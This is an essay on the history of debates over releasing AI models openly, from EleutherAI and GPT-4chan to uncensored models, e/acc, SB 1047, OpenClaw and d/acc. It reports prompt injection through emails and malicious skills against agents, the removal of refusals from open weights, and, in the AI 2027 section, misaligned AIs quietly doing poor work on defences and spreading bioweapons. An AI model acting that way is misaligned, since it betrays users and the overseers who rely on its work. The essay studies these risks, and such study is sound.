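Later research supports this premise well, but giving researchers access does not require giving it to everyone. Zelikman had suggested that OpenAI lend GPT-2 to non-profit institutions under contract. That would have kept the model from spammers, but it would have excluded most of EleutherAI's early members, who had no institution to sign for them.

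EleutherAI argued that current models were not catastrophic, since GPT-3 already existed and "we have not yet been taken over by some form of malicious AGI". EleutherAI was right that models of this size would not end the world. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-3 is weaker evidence about misuse, because OpenAI could cut off anyone who abused the model.

EleutherAI said in a post that it would not publish a model with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. Such a model would be nearly 6,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the post gave no rule for models between those sizes. Size also turned out to be a poor measure of danger, since developers later made models that were much more capable than GPT-3 with far fewer parameters. Withholding dangerous models is also in tension with releasing models for safety research, because the best model for studying a danger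 is one that nearly poses it, and that model is also the riskiest to publish.

EleutherAI argued in its post that well-funded groups would build such models anyway, and listed six comparable projects in the United States, China and South Korea. It thought OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple the method was. It also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of users would cause more than 99% of the harm, and that withholding a model would not stop them.

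The prediction was correct. By 2022 other groups had published models as large as GPT-3. But EleutherAI exaggerated when it wrote that if volunteers could do this, "just about anyone can", since its volunteers had free hardware from two companies. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast, Leahy recalled that two years earlier only a few dozen people, all in large corporations, had really known how to build such models.

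The premise is strongest for propaganda, where a government can train its own model or, as Leahy pointed out, hire people to write the posts. It is weaker for harms that a small group could cause, such as making a pathogen, because the group might be among the most dangerous users and still be unable to train a model. The argument could also be used to justify almost any release, because developers can nearly always say that someone else will soon publish something similar.

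On power, *GPT-NeoX-20B* argues that people who opposed releasing large models wanted to keep the models but stop others from using them. The paper considers companies and governments "overwhelmingly more likely" to do large-scale harm with a model than a random individual. That may be true, but a random individual is the wrong comparison, because publishing a model gives it to everyone, including the most malicious individual.

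### What researchers learned from the models

EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 papers from its own research. Neither total separates safety work from other work. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, executive director Stella Biderman told a US Senate forum in 2023 that hundreds of researchers had used the models to study how language models behave.

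Some of this research would have been impossible with GPT-3. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile word for word, and that larger models memorized more. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J was much better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in the Pile, so some of its apparent reasoning was probably memory. Both teams had to compare a model with its training text, which OpenAI had not published for GPT-3. Kevin Meng and colleagues worked out where models such as GPT-J store certain facts, then changed those facts by editing the weights.

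EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same text in the same order and saved copies throughout training. Researchers can use these copies to see when a model learns a fact or develops an unwanted behavior, and what text it had just been trained on.

This is good evidence that outsiders do useful work when they have the weights and the data. It is less clear how much this work helps with misalignment. Finding a stored fact falls far short of finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its makers' aims, and results from GPT-J may not hold for far more capable systems.

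### Whether EleutherAI sped up AI

Critics thought EleutherAI was mainly helping people build more powerful AI. A fund for AI safety work turned down a request from Leahy because it thought EleutherAI's work looked mostly like capabilities research, though it was interested in paying some of the same people to work on alignment. Companies used the Pile to train their own models. *GPT-NeoX-20B* concedes that publication might speed up capabilities research but says the benefits are greater.

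In a statement to the Senate forum, Biderman argued that the government should give open-source researchers more money because they are the "core innovation engine" of AI. Critics who think AI is already advancing too fast could cite the same claim as a reason not to fund them.

EleutherAI probably did little to speed up the leading companies, which already had larger models. It more likely helped those trying to catch up. A sympathetic writer on Less Wrong estimated EleutherAI's net effect, using the harm from the GPT-3 paper as the unit. The total ranged from 1 unit of harm to about 3.3 units of benefit. These were guesses, and the writer admitted that adding up the ranges was not a valid way to combine them.

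Almost all the benefit in that estimate came from people who became interested in safety, and very little from the models. EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* provides some evidence for this. It reports that alignment began as one channel on the server and became a central concern for many of EleutherAI's leaders, and that the founders all left to work on alignment full-time at Conjecture or OpenAI. In principle, people could have become interested in safety through the chat server even if EleutherAI had published no weights, but many members had joined to build an open GPT-3.

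The group kept some things to itself. Leahy says members discovered early that a model solves problems better if it writes out its reasoning step by step, and that they kept quiet about this for a time. But Phang and colleagues acknowledged that a group working in public cannot check everything its members say before outsiders read it.

### Leahy's change of position

In 2022 Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, an alignment research company. Unlike EleutherAI, it kept its results private unless it had a reason to publish them. Leahy compared this policy to wearing a seatbelt, a precaution in case work meant to make a model safer accidentally revealed how to make it much more powerful.

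On the Open Source Initiative podcast that year, he said people wrongly believed that EleutherAI wanted everything to be public. "That is not our stance, and it's never been our stance," he said, and he strongly disagreed with groups that did want this. He still thought publishing the existing models had done more good than harm, though elsewhere he conceded that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake. But he expected human-level AI "quite soon", and thought that "at some point, someone will create an AI system that is truly dangerous". He wanted it to be acceptable for the makers of such a system not to release it.

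When Connor Leahy formally stepped down from EleutherAI's leadership, he wrote in a statement the group published that "the alignment problem is still far from being solved". He ran Conjecture until 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent superintelligence from causing human extinction. He also argued for regulation in a 2024 article for *TIME*, "To Stop AI Killing Us, First Regulate Deepfakes", which is listed in a profile also called *Connor Leahy*.

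In 2019, 2021 and 2022, Connor Leahy held that some models should be public and others should not. This principle changed less than his estimate of how near the danger was. His work at EleutherAI is still hard to reconcile with his decision about GPT-2. In 2019 he had asked researchers to respect one another's safety concerns even if they later proved wrong. A year later OpenAI withheld GPT-3, and he helped start EleutherAI to reproduce it and publish the result.

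### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. By then other groups were publishing large models, so it could spend more time studying them and trying to make them safer to publish. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but this mostly hides what the model knows. A fairly small amount of retraining makes that knowledge available again, and hobbyists routinely remove such refusals.

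In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether it works better to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. Leahy had rejected this approach in 2021, when he told VentureBeat that AI should "learn all that can be learned about evil" and use that knowledge to fight it.

The team removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A program first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms and passed those with fewer than two. More than 90% of the collection passed. A small AI model could then read the rest and separate the dangerous documents from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

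O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on all the data. For the strictest version, they skipped the second check and removed every document with enough suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training text. For another version, they used the second check in the last stage of training, which kept some harmless biology documents.

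To measure what the models had learned, the team used a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four choices. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately.

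On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they performed about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The difference was larger when the researchers attacked their own models by retraining them on biology papers. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, more than ten times as much as the best existing safeguards had withstood. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles undid one of the leading alternatives but did not affect the filtered models.

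This is not much protection in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can do that much can probably do more. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. However, once someone has assembled a dangerous collection, others can copy it. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the text their filters had removed.

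Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When given a relevant passage, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding another safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The team notes that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. A more capable model might help more, by explaining the passage, filling in missing steps or working out the removed facts from ordinary biology.

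Filtering suits precise knowledge, which appears in only a small share of the training text. It seems to work poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. Other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes found that their models became easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs to recognize bad behaviour to avoid it. Leahy's objection may therefore be right about behaviour even if it is wrong about pathogens. Filtering would not prevent misalignment either, since an AI can pursue the wrong aims without knowing virology.

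The models in the study were small, had no training as chatbots and were less capable than other open models of their size, so the results do not establish that filtering would protect a leading model. Filtering also cannot protect the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded, and it deprives legitimate biologists of the knowledge it removes. The team also tried teaching models false biology, but this added no clear protection and often raised their scores on the test.

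EleutherAI has continued this work in 2026. It and FAR.AI, a safety research organization, run the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator, a programme on making open models safer during their initial training. Zhang had argued for publishing GPT-2 because it could only deceive people, but had wanted strict limits on anything that could help destroy them. Filtering is an attempt to publish a model without the knowledge that could help destroy people.

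## Hobbyists, unfiltered models and accelerationists, 2022 to 2026

EleutherAI's volunteers trained language models from scratch on hardware that companies lent them. Most hobbyists take the much cheaper route of downloading a model that someone else has trained and running it on their own computers. Some also fine-tune it, which means retraining it a little to change how it behaves. Running models at home became popular in August 2022, when Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions and can run on a gaming graphics card. Language models followed in early 2023. Meta had offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone leaked the weights and anyone could copy them.

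### GPT-4chan

An argument about what people should do with such models had already broken out in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than three million threads from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist abuse. Without telling the board's users, he then used the model to run bots that posted there. They made about 15,000 posts in a day, which Kilcher said was more than a tenth of the board's total. He also published the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

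According to The Verge Today, the researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner's main concern was that the model was "freely accessible". She did not object to building and testing it. She suggested a rule from medical research, under which people would register, describe their project and sign an agreement before downloading the model. On Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* discussion page, Kilcher asked her to name a concrete harm that his model made possible but GPT-J, or "a simple database of swear words", did not.

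That was a fair question about publishing the weights, and much the same as EleutherAI's argument that GPT-3 already existed. It did not excuse the bots, which deceived people who had never agreed to take part. On 21 June the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's use of the model. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, according to The Gradient and Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

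Hugging Face had no procedure for a case like this. According to a statement in the AI Incident Database, it first decided to keep the model available with warnings but switch off the tool that let visitors try it on the site. After more protests it blocked downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, as Fortune (2022) reported, and some had posted copies elsewhere. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate".

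The model also scored better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Kilcher announced that training on 4chan made models more truthful, though he admitted that the test might be at fault. Delangue thought the result taught researchers something about the limits of such tests. It shows why one reassuring score is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish.

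### Why people run models at home

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about hobbyists' reasons. It draws on 52,518 posts and more than 730,000 comments made between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum that appeared shortly after the LLaMA leak. Software grouped the posts by topic, and one researcher analysed a sample of the busiest threads in detail. The study therefore gives a good account of the arguments people made, but not of how many members agreed with them.

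Most of their reasons for preferring a model of their own were practical and did not depend on a theory about AGI. Some members complained that a company had changed its model without warning and broken their work. One used a model in therapy and did not want patients' information to leave the building. Another had a large job that cost $20 in electricity at home and would have cost $400 through the cheapest online service.

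But members also disliked having their requests refused. They called companies' safety filters "paternalistic" and compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted to write horror stories and erotic role-play, and to set their own standards. They worried little about misuse, because they thought bad actors would exist whether or not good models were available. That is true, but how much harm a bad actor can do may depend a great deal on the model.

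Volunteers on the forum decentralized the work of modifying models, but a rich company had trained those models first. When one member published a promising fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM, others donated computing power to make versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. One member wrote that creating a good model was no longer possible in "a garage or a small university lab". Others defended Meta against complaints that its licence was not truly open source, since without Llama they would have had far fewer projects.

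### Uncensored models

In his essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, gave the fullest defence of models that do not refuse requests. Many early fine-tuned models had learned from ChatGPT's answers and picked up its refusals. Hartford conceded that such limits were generally "a good thing" because they stopped a model from explaining how to make bombs. But he thought they also gave every model the outlook of American popular culture, with a progressive bias, and got in the way of legitimate work such as fiction.

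He also appealed to ownership: "It's my computer". He proposed "composable alignment", in which people start with an unrestricted model and add whatever values they want. This would suit a novelist or a religious school, but it would do nothing to stop an owner who wants to hurt people and adds no restrictions.

Hartford objected to people using the models to make bombs or drugs, but he had no way to stop them. He later asked GPT-4 to rebut his argument and published the response, which included the point that telling people not to misuse a model does not prevent misuse. He replied that both sides had some validity but his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant to continue, as 404 Media reported.

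People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals, and many have done so. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, began with 17,104 models found by searching Hugging Face for uncensored models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that about 11,000 of those models were uncensored. It also describes a separate study in which Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 uncensored models and found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests. The most active 5% of producers had made 60% of the models he profiled, so even the development of uncensored models depends heavily on a few people.

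These figures measure supply. Use is hard to measure because the models run on private computers. A public radio report carried by WYSU (2026) contained only anecdotes, such as one about a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used such a model to research explosives. This is evidence that some people want to misuse the models, but not that the answers gave them any real help.

### The physics of e/acc

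Hobbyists mostly wanted to use their models without interference, while the accelerationists wanted the fastest possible technological progress. In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced their movement, "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records that several people responded by asking what it was. *Forbes* later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

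In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos began with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation". England suggested that when energy flows through matter, it can settle into forms that are good at absorbing and using up that energy, and that this may help explain how life began. Beff Jezos extended the idea to markets and civilizations, arguing that those that capture more energy grow and replicate, and that intelligence helps them do it. He concluded that the universe favours ever more intelligent civilizations, and that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process.

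The last step does not follow, because nobody needs to help bring about an outcome that physics guarantees. If physics does not guarantee it, people need some other reason to want it. One critic also noted that chemists can use thermodynamics to work out which reactions are possible but not how fast they go, and that a reaction that releases energy too quickly can explode.

The argument gives people no particular protection either, since a misaligned AI that covered the solar system in solar panels would capture far more energy than humanity does. Beff Jezos saw no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences because he thought conscious ones would outcompete them. England's theory does not establish that they would, and even a conscious AI could have no use for people.

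Supporters of e/acc thought the greater risk was that fear would stop progress. The investor Joe Lonsdale described the movement as a response to "degrowth and doomer movements". If civilization improves by trying many things and keeping what works, regulators hinder it by forbidding some of them in advance. This argument is close to the Extropians' faith in spontaneous order. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, in the newsletter Turing Church, welcomed both the movement's libertarianism and its hope of expanding into space.

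The call for speed was also old. Yudkowsky had made it in 1996, as a teenager. But most Extropians had wanted to become superhuman themselves, while Beff Jezos wrote that e/acc had no special loyalty to biological life, which put him closer to Moravec. Many people who added "e/acc" to their Twitter names may have meant only that they liked technology. Buterin's d/acc, which would speed up defensive technologies first, kept some of the optimism without treating all progress as equally good.

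### Hotz against Leahy and Yudkowsky

George Hotz, a programmer who became famous for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, made a stronger argument for spreading AI in two debates in 2023, one with Leahy and one with Yudkowsky. He told Leahy that he did not call himself e/acc, though he thought something like it was a reasonable position.

Hotz agreed that superintelligence was coming and would be dangerous, but he feared "a single person or a small group" having it when he did not. He said that a farmer rules his chickens because he is more intelligent than they are, and that if only trusted institutions had powerful AI, everyone else would be the chickens. He expected a flood of AI-generated spam and manipulation, and thought the best protection was an AI on his own computer that worked for him. He also argued that if many AIs were competing, none could take over.

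Hotz did accept one kind of rule, a limit on any organization's share of the world's computing power. He thought no organization should control 51%, and he would consider a limit as low as 20%. This would let everyone's AI become more powerful at the same time. Leahy wanted to slow everyone down with a temporary limit on the total computing power that anyone could use to train a model.

Leahy agreed that a controllable superintelligence in the wrong hands would be terrible, perhaps worse than a misaligned one, but he did not expect anyone to have a controllable one. He thought that unless researchers solved some very hard technical problems, there would be many superintelligences that fought or bargained with one another and ignored people.

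He asked whether Hotz could make a LLaMA model that nobody could trick into breaking its instructions. Hotz said no, but argued that an AI could be on his side and still be possible to exploit. The distinction is sensible, but it undermines Hotz's plan, because a loyal AI offers little protection if a more intelligent one can talk it into changing sides. Hotz himself said that a weaker intelligence could never stand up to a stronger one.

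Leahy then asked about an imaginary weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen and that would destroy everything. Hotz answered that everyone would be dead anyway, because only extreme tyranny could prevent it, and said of that alternative, "I'd rather die". Leahy thought people could agree not to build such things without living under a tyrant, and wanted to look for ways to survive even if attackers had the advantage. Hotz was entitled to prefer death to tyranny for himself, but someone who publishes a dangerous system makes that choice for everyone else too.

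Hotz and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether superintelligences would work together. Yudkowsky expected them to cooperate and leave people out. He compared people to planets and helpful AIs to moons, and said that no number of them could outweigh a sun. The next day Hotz, who blogs as geohot (2023), wrote in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the crux was probably whether AIs would look more like formal systems or like vast tables of numbers that nobody could analyse. He expected the tables. Yudkowsky also thought superintelligences could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game he had once used to criticize AIXI. Hotz thought they could not, and was glad to have found a question that evidence could settle.

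Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had shown that some simple programs can cooperate in this game by reading each other's code and proving what the other will do. Hotz could not see how practical AIs would prove such things about each other. He added that showing an opponent your source code is the last thing you want to do in a negotiation. Even if an AI did show its code, the other side would have to check that the AI was actually running it.

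Hotz was probably right that such proofs would be difficult. But countries and criminal gangs make deals without reading one another's minds, so AIs might also cooperate without proofs. If they could not, superintelligences would be permanently at war, with people living in the middle of it. Hotz thought the AIs would go after easier resources first, such as Jupiter, and that any threat to people would be a problem for later generations.

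So his argument again needs a slow takeoff. In his blog post he estimated that humanity's brains had 80,000 times the computing power of all the world's machines, a gap that would take about 16 doublings to close. That would take 64 years at his rate of one doubling every four years, but 16 at one doubling a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has since grown faster than that. The comparison also assumes that billions of brains add up to one large brain. Yudkowsky pointed out that no group of people, however well they practised together, could beat the best chess program.

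### California's SB 1047

These disagreements became practical in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

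Lee and colleagues found that some members of r/LocalLLaMA saw the shutdown rule as requiring a "kill switch" that no open model could have, since nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. Critics there suspected large companies of using "safety" as an excuse to get rules that would protect them from competition. Some members welcomed the release of weights because it made future laws harder to apply, and one wrote that "enforcement becomes pointless" once the models are out.

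The complaint about the kill switch was out of date by the time the bill passed, because amendments had limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled. The bill would not have covered ordinary hobbyists either, since it set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The more serious objection was that a company such as Meta would have kept some responsibility for what people did with cheap modifications of its models, and might have stopped publishing them as a result. Hobbyists who depended on those models had good reason to worry about that.

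However, if publishing a model makes every later rule unenforceable, as they argue, anyone who thinks a rule might one day be necessary has a reason to be careful about publication now.

### OpenClaw

By 2026 hobbyists were also running agents, programs that let an AI model act on a computer as well as answer questions. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. According to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026), it became enormously popular in January 2026. It runs on the user's machine, where it can read files, send messages and run commands, though the model it uses often belongs to a large company.

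An agent with this much access can do a lot of damage if someone deceives it. An attacker might put instructions in an email, and the agent might follow them when it reads the message. Another danger comes from "skills", add-ons that people share through the website ClawHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported that more than 230 malicious skills appeared in less than a week. The security firm Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it checked in the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, another security company's research group.

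OpenClaw is a good test of the idea that many readers make open code safer. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 published security advisories between 31 January and 15 May, or almost six a day. Such a high number means that the software had many faults, but also that many people were looking for them and reporting them.

Finding a fault in the code does not protect someone who runs an old copy or sets it up badly. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet, and that a stranger could use known attacks to run commands on more than 15,000 of them.

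In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and related topics and found 162 that described concrete security concerns. The replies contained 543 suggested precautions, such as giving the agent access to fewer files, running it on a separate machine and requiring a person to approve risky actions. Most of this advice was sound, but each user had to find and apply it.

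In February OpenClaw announced that the scanning service VirusTotal would check every skill on ClawHub, and that the site would block any judged malicious. The developers admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary English may not look like a virus. Unit 42 later found malicious skills that had got through, including one too large for the scanners.

Developers sometimes chose convenience over security. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, included a sandbox to isolate untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). In September the security company Trail of Bits completed an audit that confirmed 24 faults, none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the developers fixed every fault that needed action.

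Much of this protection depended on a few people who controlled central services. ClawHub's operators could block a bad skill for everyone who used the site, as Hugging Face had blocked GPT-4chan, but they could not protect people who got skills elsewhere. The audit was part of a programme run by OpenAI, which Steinberger had joined earlier in the year.

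## Defensive decentralization and the evidence on attack and defence, 2023 to 2026

OpenClaw spread to hundreds of thousands of computers before most of its users knew how to protect them. Vitalik Buterin had argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, a programme he called d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration.

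Buterin agreed with e/acc that delaying useful technology costs lives. But he thought AI might overtake humans as the planet's most capable species, and might then kill everyone. He also feared a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refused orders, whereas robots would obey and AI could watch everybody. He complained that too many plans to save the world involved giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

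He proposed working on four kinds of defence:

| Kind of defence | What it protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, disasters and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, and local production of necessities |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, tests of wastewater, and vaccines with published recipes |
| Cyber | Hacking and theft | Hardened operating systems, secure chips and cryptography |
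| Information | Scams and false claims | Community Notes on Twitter, prediction markets, and software that warns of fraud |

People can agree on who the attacker is more easily in cyber defence than in information defence. Someone who empties a stranger's bank account is plainly a thief, but people often disagree about which political claims are lies.

Buterin thinks defence and decentralization support each other. When attacks are easy, people turn to a strong protector, who may then stay in charge. When defence is easy, small communities can look after themselves. His main example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its provinces and survived among stronger neighbours partly because of its mountains. Mountains can protect a bad government just as well, so easy defence alone does not make a society free. That is one reason d/acc favours tools that people can use without depending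 on a central authority.

The market does not always reward such tools. The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, objected that Buterin had not said what would change the market's incentives. In his sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin proposes better ways to fund projects that benefit everybody, and legal liability for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe, each a partial answer. Liability would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their machines, though it would also punish people who had been hacked.

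### Buterin's doubts about many AIs

Although he favours decentralization, Buterin does not expect many rival AIs to keep one another in check automatically. He calls a world of balanced AIs "inherently unstable", partly because of his experience with Ethereum. The people who run its network can choose among several programs, and the community tried to stop any one from dominating. The most popular program's share fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people campaigned to reduce it. If AIs were more capable than people, nobody could restore the balance in this way.

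In an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, he connected the problem to the way AI grows. If one AI is always six months behind another and both double in ability every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. But suppose growth accelerates so that ability is proportional to one divided by the time left before some date. The leader is then 1.5 times as capable a year before that date, and 7 times as capable a month before it. No real AI would become infinitely capable on that date, but the example shows that the gap in ability can widen even when the delay stays constant.

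Buterin still preferred balance to monopoly, and so did people who answered his polls on social media. He asked whether they would rather give one group a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or delay the technology by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small and probably reached mostly people who already followed him, but they suggest that people may not trust a single international project to build superintelligence, whoever is in charge.

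In a later essay, "Balance of power", he asked individual projects to deal with the same problem. According to ForkLog, he thinks every serious project should plan how to stop power from concentrating inside it, just as it plans how to pay for itself. His example is Lido, a service that holds 24% of the currency people have pledged to secure Ethereum but divides control among many independent operators.

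He thinks even good defences would not be enough in the long run, because he expects someone will eventually build a superintelligence that people with ordinary tools cannot match. His preferred solution is for people to merge with AI, beginning with devices that connect brains to computers. d/acc is meant to help humanity survive until then.

### An emergency limit on computing

Critics concerned about AI safety told Buterin that there might not be time for this. If AGI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and someone would have to slow down the dangerous ones. He considered this the most convincing objection to his first essay.

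*d/acc* therefore includes an emergency measure for use if legal liability is too weak. Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. New industrial AI chips, but not those in home computers, would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one without military ties, approved their use every week. Each approval would cover all of these chips worldwide, so the bodies could not spare a favoured company or army while shutting down everyone else.

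This is a central authority over computing, the hardest part of AI to decentralize. Buterin limits its power by letting it stop everyone but not choose who continues. But any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and could demand something in return for signing. Governments might also let their armies keep chips without the control, and Buterin thinks armies are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

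He admits that both liability and the pause are stopgaps. He estimates that a laptop can do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, so a limit on large machines works only for a while. The pause is useful if people spend it building defences.

### Whether anyone would build the defences

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story gives the leading AI almost godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences about where they are now, even though doctors in the story can cure cancer and ageing by 2029.

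Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut, though he put the combined effect at 10 to 20 times. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number to one or fewer and outbreaks would die out, but measles would still spread after a 10-fold cut. The estimate assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment and follows the advice.

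Buterin accepted that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. He hoped only to make failure likely enough to deter a powerful AI from attacking. He was more optimistic about computer security, and expected developers eventually to use AI to find every serious fault in critical software before releasing it. Like Hotz, he wanted each person to have their own loyal AI to defend them against a superhumanly persuasive one, even if theirs was slightly weaker.

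Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that in this ending nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. If all the most capable AIs are misaligned, people will be asking misaligned AIs to design the defences. The AIs could work hard on projects that don't matter and do poor work on those that would stop them.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought this might expose the AIs. A company's staff could ask human experts to list the 50 best defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would look suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what was suspicious. He pointed out that OpenAI does not do everything outsiders would recommend to prevent a concentration of power, yet few people treat this as proof of bad intentions.

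Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI could be expected to stay ahead, nobody had built one to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. His example shows that a possible defence may not arrive in time, though not that defences are impossible.

Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that hostility to open source was becoming more dangerous, and that building one dominant AI should not be the only plan. He would have been more hopeful if several companies had stayed within three months of one another. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected that making its AI trustworthy would put a company more than three months behind. Davidson thought that even a six-month delay might not matter, since building the machinery for a takeover could take years.

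Buterin's defences therefore depend on somebody having an AI that is trustworthy and close to the best. He still supports alignment research and slowing down superintelligence, and says that work to make frontier AI more capable is not good just because it is open source.

### The objection that one weapon is enough

A stronger objection is that some weapons may have no adequate defence. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post on Less Wrong, argues that d/acc has to succeed against every cheap weapon that could destroy civilization, while an attacker needs only one that works. If defenders prepare for a single pandemic of ordinary germs, an attacker can release two at once or turn to "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. Countries could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on shooting down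 nuclear missiles, and an enemy could still deliver a bomb in a shipping container.

The post adds that training an AI of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so the longer governments wait, the more people they will need to watch to keep the technology from spreading. The writer therefore wants a central authority, probably the United States and China together, to control the dangerous abilities before anyone else has them. Everyone else could still use AI for safe purposes such as medicine.

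If each actor with a very capable AI has an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one of *n* actors does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 0.5% for 5 actors and about 63% for 1,000.

The result changes a great deal if defences work, or if the actors are not independent:

| Assumption | 5 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actors, no defences | 0.5% | 63% |
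| Defences stop 99% of disasters | 0.005% | 1% |
| Defences stop 99.5% of disasters | 0.0025% | 0.5% |
| All use the same AI, and either all of them fail or none do | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Defences that stop 99.5% of disasters would make 1,000 actors about as safe as 5 actors without defences. d/acc is an attempt to reach that sort of figure. It might be possible for diseases and software, but the figure has to hold for every kind of attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

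The last row applies best to misalignment, because copies of one AI share its hidden flaws and adding more copies does not make a flaw more likely. It does not apply to misuse, because people with the same AI have different intentions, and having more of them raises the chance that one wants a catastrophe.

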